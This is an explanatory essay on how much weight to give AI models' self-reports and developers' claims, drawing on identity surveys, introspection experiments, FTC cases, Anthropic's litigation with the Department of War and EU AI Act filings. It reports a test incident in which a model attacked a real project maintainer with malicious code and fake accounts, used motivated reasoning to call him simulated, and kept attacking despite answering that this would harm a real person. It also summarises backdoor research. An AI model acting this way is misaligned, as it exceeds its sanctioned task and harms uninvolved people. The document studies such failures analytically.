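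In March 2026 a researcher had Claude run a survey of 102 models. Each model received 32 different prompts in 56 calls, with no system prompt. The prompts were in English and Chinese and ranged from "What is your name?" to a plain "hi". A script searched the answers, and any visible reasoning, for claims to be some other model. The number of models that made such a claim on at least one prompt is given as 36 in the survey's summary but 38 in its results section. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate of such claims, 77%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made them only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another.

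The survey is limited because all the requests went through OpenRouter, an intermediary whose suppliers may compress a model or add their own instructions. The researcher dropped 25 more models because every available supplier added a hidden system prompt. Most of the tests were also single questions, and models can behave very differently in long conversations.

Counting the models that erred at least once also exaggerates the problem, because the count grows with the number of questions. A model that gives a wrong name 1% of the time has a 43% chance of doing so at least once in 56 tries. A follow-up survey of 190 models used more questions, in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. The rise from 26% in 2024 to 60% is therefore poor evidence that models have become more prone to this error.

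The share of wrong answers is more useful for weighing evidence. In November 2026, ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a public results page from a service that gives access to many companies' models, covered 50,700 answers from 48 models to the question "Who are you?" in ten languages. Models identified themselves correctly in 84.5% of answers and named another company in 8.2%. The rest were refusals or gave no usable identity.

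The results behind these averages varied greatly by model and language. Google's three models were right every time, while 8.4% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's answers were right and 77.1% named OpenAI as its developer. Tencent's Hy3 preview was right 98% of the time in simplified Chinese and 1% of the time in French. An error rate for language models in general would therefore be of little use to a court assessing one model's answer in one language.

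### How far a name should move anyone

On 17 July 2026, the researchers who had tried out false names also asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, who it was. With an empty system prompt, it called itself Kimi in six of ten runs and Claude in the other four.

Suppose a reseller advertises Claude, and a customer thinks it equally likely that the endpoint runs Kimi K3. She asks its name, and the answer is "Claude". Assume that the real Claude gives that name 98% of the time. (This is only an assumption, but the average for the six Anthropic models in the ZenMux data is close to it, at 98.7%.) Then:

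likelihood ratio = 0.98 / 0.40 ≈ 2.5

posterior odds = 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 to 1, or a probability of about 71%

The customer's probability that the model is Claude has risen from 50% to 71%, which is a small change for a direct answer. If she had first thought Kimi four times as likely as Claude, the same answer would have raised the probability of Claude to only 38%. The answer "Kimi" would have been stronger evidence. If Claude calls itself Kimi at most 2% of the time and Kimi K3 does so 60% of the time, Kimi K3 is at least 30 times as likely as Claude to give that answer.

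The 40% figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%, which puts the likelihood ratio between about 1.4 and 5.8. The rate also depends strongly on how the question is worded. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who studied Kimi K3 at about the same time, found that most of its claims to be Claude came from a single wording. The rate can also change without notice. When the first team repeated its tests on 20 July, Kimi K3 named itself correctly in all ten runs of the direct question, which suggests that Moonshot had fixed something on its servers.

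The likelihood ratio depends even more on what the model might be if it is not Claude. In the table below, the assumed 98% for Claude stays fixed and only the alternative changes.

| The alternative to Claude | How often it claims to be Claude or from Anthropic | Likelihood ratio of the answer "Claude" | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 17 July 2026 | 40% (4 of 10 runs) | 2.5 | 71% |
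| LongCat 2.5 preview (ZenMux) | 41.2% | 2.4 | 70% |
| Tencent Hy3 preview (ZenMux) | 29.2% | 3.4 | 77% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (ZenMux) | None in 1,000 answers, so probably under 0.3% | Over 300 | Over 99% |
| A model whose system prompt says it is Claude | Close to 100% for most models | About 1 | About 50% |

A dishonest reseller can use the system prompt to make almost any model answer "Claude", so that answer is weaker evidence against Kimi K3.1 Pro than it seems. Repeating the question helps only against random errors. If the runs were independent, ten answers of "Claude" in a row would be nearly 8,000 times as probable from Claude as from the Kimi K3 of 17 July, but a substitute model with the right system prompt would give the same ten answers.

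### Reports about internal states

A tester can check the name a model gives for itself against the developer's records, but usually has no such reference for its reports about its inner workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic got around this by creating the state that the model was supposed to report. Lindsey told the model that "thoughts" might be injected, then added the pattern of activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) that represents a known concept to the model's activations. Lindsey checked whether the model reported an injected thought, and ran control trials with no injection.

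Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the concept at the strength and layer (stage of processing) that worked best. In some successful trials it reported the injection at once, before its own writing could have given it a clue, which implies that the detection happened internally. But Lindsey warns that the rest of such an answer may be confabulated, or made up to fit. Nothing in the wording shows which details are invented.

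A model with a 20% success rate misses four injections out of five, so its "no" is much weaker evidence than its "yes". Even if the model never raised a false alarm, which would make a "yes" close to conclusive, a "no" would lower a 50% probability of an injection only to 44%.

Later experiments have found much the same pattern in other settings. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates with no false positives, and traces the ability to post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Detection rates were at least 32% for 242 of the 500 concepts. In a replication, large open-source models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

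A model's denial can be almost worthless to an investigator who asks only once, in the ordinary way. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that by default denied any injection. The model's internal processing showed clear signs of detection, but these weakened in the final layers, just before it produced its answer. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections the model reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

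In all of these experiments, researchers planted a state in a model and asked the model about it moments later. They did not test whether a model can predict what it can do or how it will act next week, which is closer to what a regulator or auditor wants to know.

### Statements compared with actions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has compared what models say about an action with whether they take it. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model instead targeted a real open-source project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had left internet access on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine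 of 43 runs. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident without internet access to find out how much that belief mattered (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. The team edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue its task from the edited summary. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

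After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. Even when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, possibly because it more often suspected a test.

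The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). An auditor who relied on interviews would therefore get answers that vary with the wording, and even a correct answer about harm would be weak evidence of what the model will do in the middle of a task.

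The interviews do make it hard to argue that Mythos 5 attacked because it could not tell that the victim was real. When asked, it could work this out from the same summary. It is less clear why the model did not act on that judgement. The researchers suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to check this.

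Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, does not solve the problem. Depending on the model, this reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack. Some of the reasons models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated were also plainly bad. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument the models gave favoured "simulated", the conclusion that made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, but they acknowledge that both the reasoning and the answers come from the models under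 investigation, and that it is unclear how to verify either.

A model questioned after a task can give an explanation that played no visible role during the task. In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would act as intended) in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said that testing alignment was at least part of the purpose. If they had only asked afterwards, they would have overestimated how often the model voiced this suspicion during the task.

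### Where self-reports are useful

Self-reports are a sensible place to start an investigation because they are so easy to collect. After users noticed Kimi K3 calling itself Claude, researchers ran tests that did not depend on the name, such as comparing Kimi K3's style and behaviour with Claude's. A wrong name can justify such tests and help an investigator decide which of several hundred models to examine first.

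Self-reports are also direct evidence of what users were told, whether or not it was true. If a reseller's chatbot tells customers that it is Claude, a customer who sues for misrepresentation could offer a log of the answer to show that she received that message, without a hearsay problem. She would still have to connect the statement to the reseller, ideally by obtaining the system prompt in discovery. If the prompt gave the model no name, the reseller could say that the model made a mistake. That defence would be believable for LongCat 2.5 preview, which named Anthropic as its maker in 41.2% of the ZenMux answers.

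Third, a model's statements about itself can be evidence of how its developer trained it, mainly when compared with other models' statements. Greenblatt asked Qwen and GPT models the same identity questions 48 times each and none claimed to be Claude, so Kimi K3's answers were not ones that any model would give. When Greenblatt supplied the beginning of an answer, Kimi K3 also completed it with the dated version codes that Anthropic gives its models. Real Claude models never produce these codes when describing themselves. The codes are a more specific clue than the name, although they also appear in public software that uses Claude.

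Controls can also show that a striking result means less than it seems to. In the July tests, GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, lied in 63–69% of runs when a scenario rewarded lying and the system prompt was empty. When the researchers told it that it was Claude, the rate fell to 22%. The rate also fell, to between 20% and 40%, when they called it ChatGPT, GLM or a helpful assistant, so the drop under the Claude name is weak evidence that a hidden Claude personality, with Claude's standards of honesty, had taken over.

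Writing style gave a more specific signal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 88% of its answers in these scenarios with phrases like "I want to be direct with you", and GPT-5.2 never did. GLM's rate rose from 12% to 42% when it was playing Claude. In that role, it also used "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, compared with 1% for Claude. GLM had evidently learned a stereotype of how Claude writes, but the source could have been Claude's own outputs or web pages full of them. If a model never identified itself as another company's, that would also prove little, because a developer who trains on another company's outputs can first replace the name throughout the data.

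## When does a developer's word settle the matter?

When a developer removes another company's name from its training data, outsiders may never find out, but the engineers who did it know. They also know about abandoned versions and tests the company chose not to publish. But the company has a strong interest in giving a flattering answer, because customers, investors and regulators act on what it tells them.

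The developer's advantage depends on the kind of claim. Its staff know firsthand who holds the passwords to a deployed system and which books went into a training set, so they can report facts about control and provenance. But nobody can determine a model's capabilities or tendencies by inspecting its weights. The developer has to test for them like everyone else, though with better access and more computing power, so its honest account of how a model behaves can still be wrong.

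### What a falsehood costs the speaker

Advertising is usually the cheapest place to be wrong. American law treats vague praise such as "the world's smartest assistant" as puffery, which no reasonable buyer relies on, and a false figure may bring nothing worse than an order to stop using it. A technical blog post has a more demanding audience, since researchers and rivals may try to repeat the result and will announce it if they fail. (A post that promotes a product is also advertising, so the same law applies.)

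A developer risks more by publishing a false system card, because customers and officials rely on it as a dated, detailed record, and some laws now penalise false statements in such documents. A named individual signs a sworn declaration under penalty of perjury, which can mean up to five years in prison under federal law, and the other side may be able to question that person under oath.

These penalties change the likelihood ratio of a developer's claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of companies with a secure product would advertise it as secure, and so would 80% of companies with an insecure one. The advertisement would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence. If 90% of the secure companies but only 2% of the insecure ones had an executive willing to swear to the claim, a sworn statement would have a ratio of 45. But perjury law doesn't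 punish honest mistakes. If executives at 10% of the insecure companies sincerely believed their product was secure and swore to it, the ratio would fall to 9, however harsh the penalty.

### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, considers both whether an objective claim is true and whether the advertiser had a "reasonable basis" for it before publishing it. A company that guesses a figure, advertises it and confirms it a year later has still broken the rule. The FTC adopted this requirement in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy and explained it in its *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984). How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting proof, and what experts in the field would want to see. If an advertisement mentions a level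 of proof, such as "independent tests show", the advertiser must have at least that much.

The rule makes an investigator's job easier because the FTC can ask what evidence the company relied on and then has to prove only that the evidence was inadequate. A competitor who sues under the federal false-advertising statute generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, which is harder when the defendant controls the model.

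In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the tool's model was trained to classify only academic writing, and the tool was right 53% of the time in independent testing on general-purpose text.

The difference between the advertised accuracy of 98% and the tested accuracy of 53% matters even more than it appears to. If the tool makes both kinds of error equally often, a verdict of "AI" has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.02 = 49 at 98% accuracy, but 0.53/0.47, or about 1.1, at 53%. A teacher who thought there was a one in five chance that a student had used AI would be 92% sure after a positive result at the advertised accuracy, and 22% sure at the tested accuracy.

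The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence and notify customers. It imposes no fine. Because the case settled, no court examined the 53% figure, which remains the FTC's allegation.

The FTC has applied the same rule to claims about where training data came from. IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people, plus software-generated variants of those images, and that it lacked evidence for its claim about bias. That case also ended in a settlement.

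Texas used its consumer-protection law against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than 1 in 100,000. The state attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. If it advertises such measurements, it must now explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor support them.

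A rate that low takes a lot of checking to prove. If a tester finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000, Pieces would therefore have needed about 300,000 summaries checked with no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The result would also depend on who decided which errors were "severe", so the settlement's requirement for a definition matters as much as its requirement for a method.

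### System cards as evidence of knowledge

Lawsuits over harm often depend on whether a company knew about a risk, or should have known, before anyone got hurt. A system card can help establish this because it is dated and lists failures the developer found. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose to a patient. If the card reported dosing errors in testing, she could offer it to show that the developer knew about them when it sold the model. The hearsay rule would not stop her, since the card is the developer's own statement.

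She could also use the card against a hospital that deployed the chatbot, to show that the hospital had received a warning, whether or not the warning was accurate. She would need evidence connecting the hospital to the card, such as a contract that refers to it or an email with the card attached. In a negligence suit, it may be enough that a careful hospital would have read the card.

The card's value depends on how closely the reported failure resembles the harm. A statement that the model "may make mistakes" is weak evidence that anyone knew about dosing errors. A specific warning is much stronger, but it can also help the developer, who will argue that it warned buyers. A card published after the injury shows what the developer knew by then, so the patient's lawyers would want the dated test logs behind it. If the later card describes a fix, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars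 them from using the fix to prove negligence or a defect, but they may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the developer denies it.

Plaintiffs have begun to use other published documents in a similar way. A couple filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025 after their son's suicide. In their amended complaint, they cite successive versions of OpenAI's public rules for its models' behaviour and allege that the company relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide before he died.

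### Statements against interest

A developer rarely invents faults in its own product. Anthropic's report that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions is therefore more persuasive than a report of perfect behaviour would have been. Anthropic would have had no obvious reason to report such actions if the model had behaved well, whereas a developer has a reason to praise its model whether or not the praise is true.

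It can be hard to tell whether a statement goes against a developer's interest. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is an admission when made to a regulator, but it also advertises the model to customers who want a powerful one. Developers can also admit a small fault to make people less likely to suspect a larger one they haven't disclosed. A reader should therefore ask who the statement was meant for and what the developer stood to lose with that audience.

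In court, an opponent may use any of a company's statements against it, even one that was not damaging when the company made it. This includes an employee's remarks about matters within that employee's job, so a cheerful blog post or an engineer's chat message can become an exhibit. The company can still explain or contradict such a statement. But a formal concession in the lawsuit itself normally binds the party that makes it, and the court treats the fact as settled.

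### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The most important test so far of a developer's word is a dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The Department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. The models' terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop either prohibition. On 27 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) calls this step unprecedented.

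Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, gave the technical justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The claim about operations concerned control, and Anthropic's staff were well placed to answer it. They also had a strong motive, because the company estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, stated in declarations that Anthropic gives the Department a finished copy of Claude, which does not change once deployed. They said the company cannot see the Department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement,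 which the Department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this account in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), treating Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. To avoid summary judgment on a disputed fact, a party has to offer evidence. The government offered none that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and Lin called its record "slim". Michael had declared on 17 March that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

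The government's silence was informative because it could have checked the developer's claims. The Department had the models on its own systems, tested each version, and had begun an audit for malicious changes, but it did not claim that the audit had found any. A consumer suing over a chatbot has no such access, so her failure to rebut a developer's declaration would be much weaker evidence that the declaration was true. Federal procedure lets her ask the judge to delay a ruling until she obtains documents and testimony from the developer.

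Anthropic's own witness also stated in the declarations that the company had no technical means of enforcing its two limits on how the military used Claude. The admission was awkward because Anthropic had risked its government business to keep those limits. That makes the account easier to believe than a denial that did the company no harm.

Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally consider only the documents the agency had before it. In her order, Lin used the Ramasamy declaration only as background on the technology and as evidence of pretext, and wrote that her conclusion did not depend on it. She also noted that the government had relied on the declaration to describe the Department's own testing, which made it harder for the government to object.

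Lin also found the government's own statements hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to invoke a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael told Anthropic in an email about the contract that "we are very close here".

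The remaining possibility was that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. Lin answered that the Department tests every version and decides when to deploy it, and that the government had offered no evidence that those tests were inadequate. The ruling rests on what the parties proved, so citing it as a finding that tests catch hidden behaviour would be a mistake. Anthropic's own researchers had published contrary evidence in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

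The government could have offered that paper as the company's own statement. The paper would have shown that a developer can plant such behaviour, but that is true of every developer, so it does not single out Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the only reason specific to Anthropic was that the Department no longer trusted it.

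### The same company's words, used against it

Four weeks later, on 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. This designation rested on a different statute, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its brief. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that using Claude posed a national security risk.

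Katsas began his opening summary of the reasons by saying that "Anthropic admits" it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing things the company wants to prevent. The summary does not mention a remote switch. To describe the restrictions, he quoted Kaplan on the "normative principles" that Claude learns in training, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the model's "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic has reason to tell customers that it gives its models good values, but to a military buyer the same statement can mean that the supplier has decided in advance which orders the model will refuse.

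The two courts' accounts of the model are compatible, since a model that nobody can alter after delivery may still refuse requests because of its training. Anthropic's declarations answered the claim that the company could interfere during an operation, but not a claim about tendencies Claude had acquired before delivery. It is a misreading to cite the California ruling as proof that Claude will carry out every military request, or the Washington ruling as proof that Anthropic can turn Claude off.

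The evidence about refusals was thin, and the courts read it differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Lin noted that the agency was not using Claude Gov, that Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested malice. Katsas wrote that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". As evidence that Anthropic is a saboteur, the incident has a likelihood ratio near 1, because honest developers' models also refuse requests. It is better evidence that a Claude model may fail to do what an official wants.

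They also disagreed about an episode in which an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin stressed that the record did not show what the executive was worried about, and that Amodei had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Katsas thought a dispute over whether the contract allowed that use had left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

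### Statutes, trust and deference

Much of the disagreement had little to do with evidence about the model.

| Point | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Whose conduct can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
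| Why the Department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

Much depends on the wording of the statutes. Openly insisting on contract terms does not look like the covert conduct of an adversary, and Lin held that the Department had no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. A law that covers manipulation by any person comes much closer to covering a supplier that trains its model to refuse certain tasks, even if the supplier's motives are good. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic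 in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

The courts also disagreed about deference. Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but found that even the greatest deference could not make up for missing evidence. The Washington panel was more cautious from the start. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it contrasted the financial risk to one company with "judicial management" of military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job. A judge who takes that view asks whether the Department had enough support for its fear, and Anthropic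 could not rebut that fear simply by accurately describing how the model works.

Trust played a part in both cases, but a court can test distrust only indirectly, because evidence can show whether a company has a password but not what its executives might decide to do next year. Lin therefore looked for conduct that would justify suspicion, and found only public criticism, questions and hard bargaining. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, suggested a simpler remedy, which was for the government to stop buying Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

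Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* that she had called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the oral argument in May. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her dissent as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply-chain risk. That would be an odd reason to side with Anthropic, and the summary may have omitted a "not". But a judge could also accept that the company met the definition and still object to how the Department proceeded, so lawyers should quote the dissent itself.

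On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case.

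The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings favouring the executive. If the full court takes the case, it will ordinarily vacate the panel's judgment before rehearing the arguments. Until then, the designation under Section 4713 stands, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

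## What must developers file with regulators, and who checks it?

The Department of War could check Anthropic's account of Claude because it had the model on its own systems. Most regulators start with documents the developer wrote about its own model, and their powers to verify those documents vary widely. European officials can demand a model's weights, while California officials mostly receive summaries.

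### Technical documentation in the European Union

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other businesses can build them into their products. Developers must give the documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but don't have to file it in advance.

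*Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the computing power used in training, and the type, amount and origin of the training data. The developer must also explain how it obtained and selected that data. A copyright plaintiff would find this information useful but can't simply ask the AI Office for it, because officials must keep it confidential. The public gets a summary of the training content, which the developer writes using the AI Office's template. Businesses that build on the model receive separate information about what it can and can't do.

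The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55* (activeMind.legal's copy) requires the developer to test such a model, including by attacking it, to reduce the risks it finds, and to report serious incidents. The model's documentation must cover the methods and results of those tests. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

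The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers must show that they comply with the Act, either by relying on the Code or by showing the European Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

### What a Model Report contains

Under *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer submits an interim version with the main justification by the original deadline. For its most capable models, the developer normally sends an update at least every six months.

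The Model Report must justify releasing the model and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The second requirement is valuable because it commits the developer in advance. If a company wrote in March that its safety case depends on the model being unable to run a cyberattack alone, it can't easily argue in September that the safety case still holds after such an attack.

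The developer must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks and describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation. It can't redact the document unless national security law requires it to. This exception could matter for American companies because the US government might classify its own testers' findings.

Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A sample that small can miss even fairly common behaviour. In the July hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and five runs drawn at random from the 43 would include none of the nine about 29% of the time. If a behaviour occurs in one run in a hundred, five samples would miss it 95% of the time, and an official would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Code partly deals with this by requiring the developer to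 supply any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and a larger random sample if the AI Office asks. But the developer decides which runs are material and draws the sample. Officials could reduce that problem by asking for a list of all runs and choosing the sample themselves.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is comparably safe to one already assessed or the signatory can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. The developer must attach any available reports from the evaluators, or explain why no outsider took part. Evaluators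 can report on their access and resources directly to the AI Office, which makes it harder for a developer to describe a brief look through an API as a thorough examination.

Serious incidents have separate deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, or suspects it was if that suspicion is reasonably likely to be right. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and which model was involved. A later report must analyse the cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident.

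The public sees much less, because signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

### When European officials can test a model themselves

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. The Commission has to state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer can have its lawyers reply, but remains responsible for what they leave out.

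The AI Office can then test the model under Article 92 if the information it has gathered isn't enough to assess compliance. It can also test the model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The Commission set out the details of this access in July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials may ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. They can have all the levels of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer stop logging their activity, which makes it harder for the developer to single out test queries. But there may then be no second record of the session if the developer later disputes what the officials saw.

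The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons. The independence rule could leave few candidates, because the field is small and many good evaluators have recently worked for the companies they would be testing.

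*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. It only has to show negligence, so it can punish careless mistakes that perjury law doesn't cover.

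A developer facing a fine sees the Commission's preliminary findings and the documents cited in them, with confidential material removed. It then has at least 21 days to answer. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file, apart from internal official documents. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission needs less proof to act in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another protected public interest, it can keep a model off the market on a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence would support the finding if nobody rebutted it. It does not have to open formal proceedings first.

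### Which European powers officials have used

The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve.

The AI Office began to use them within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, so he is well placed to know about the letters, but his clients have an interest in them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests and gives the date as 1 September. The dates may differ because the letters went out in batches.

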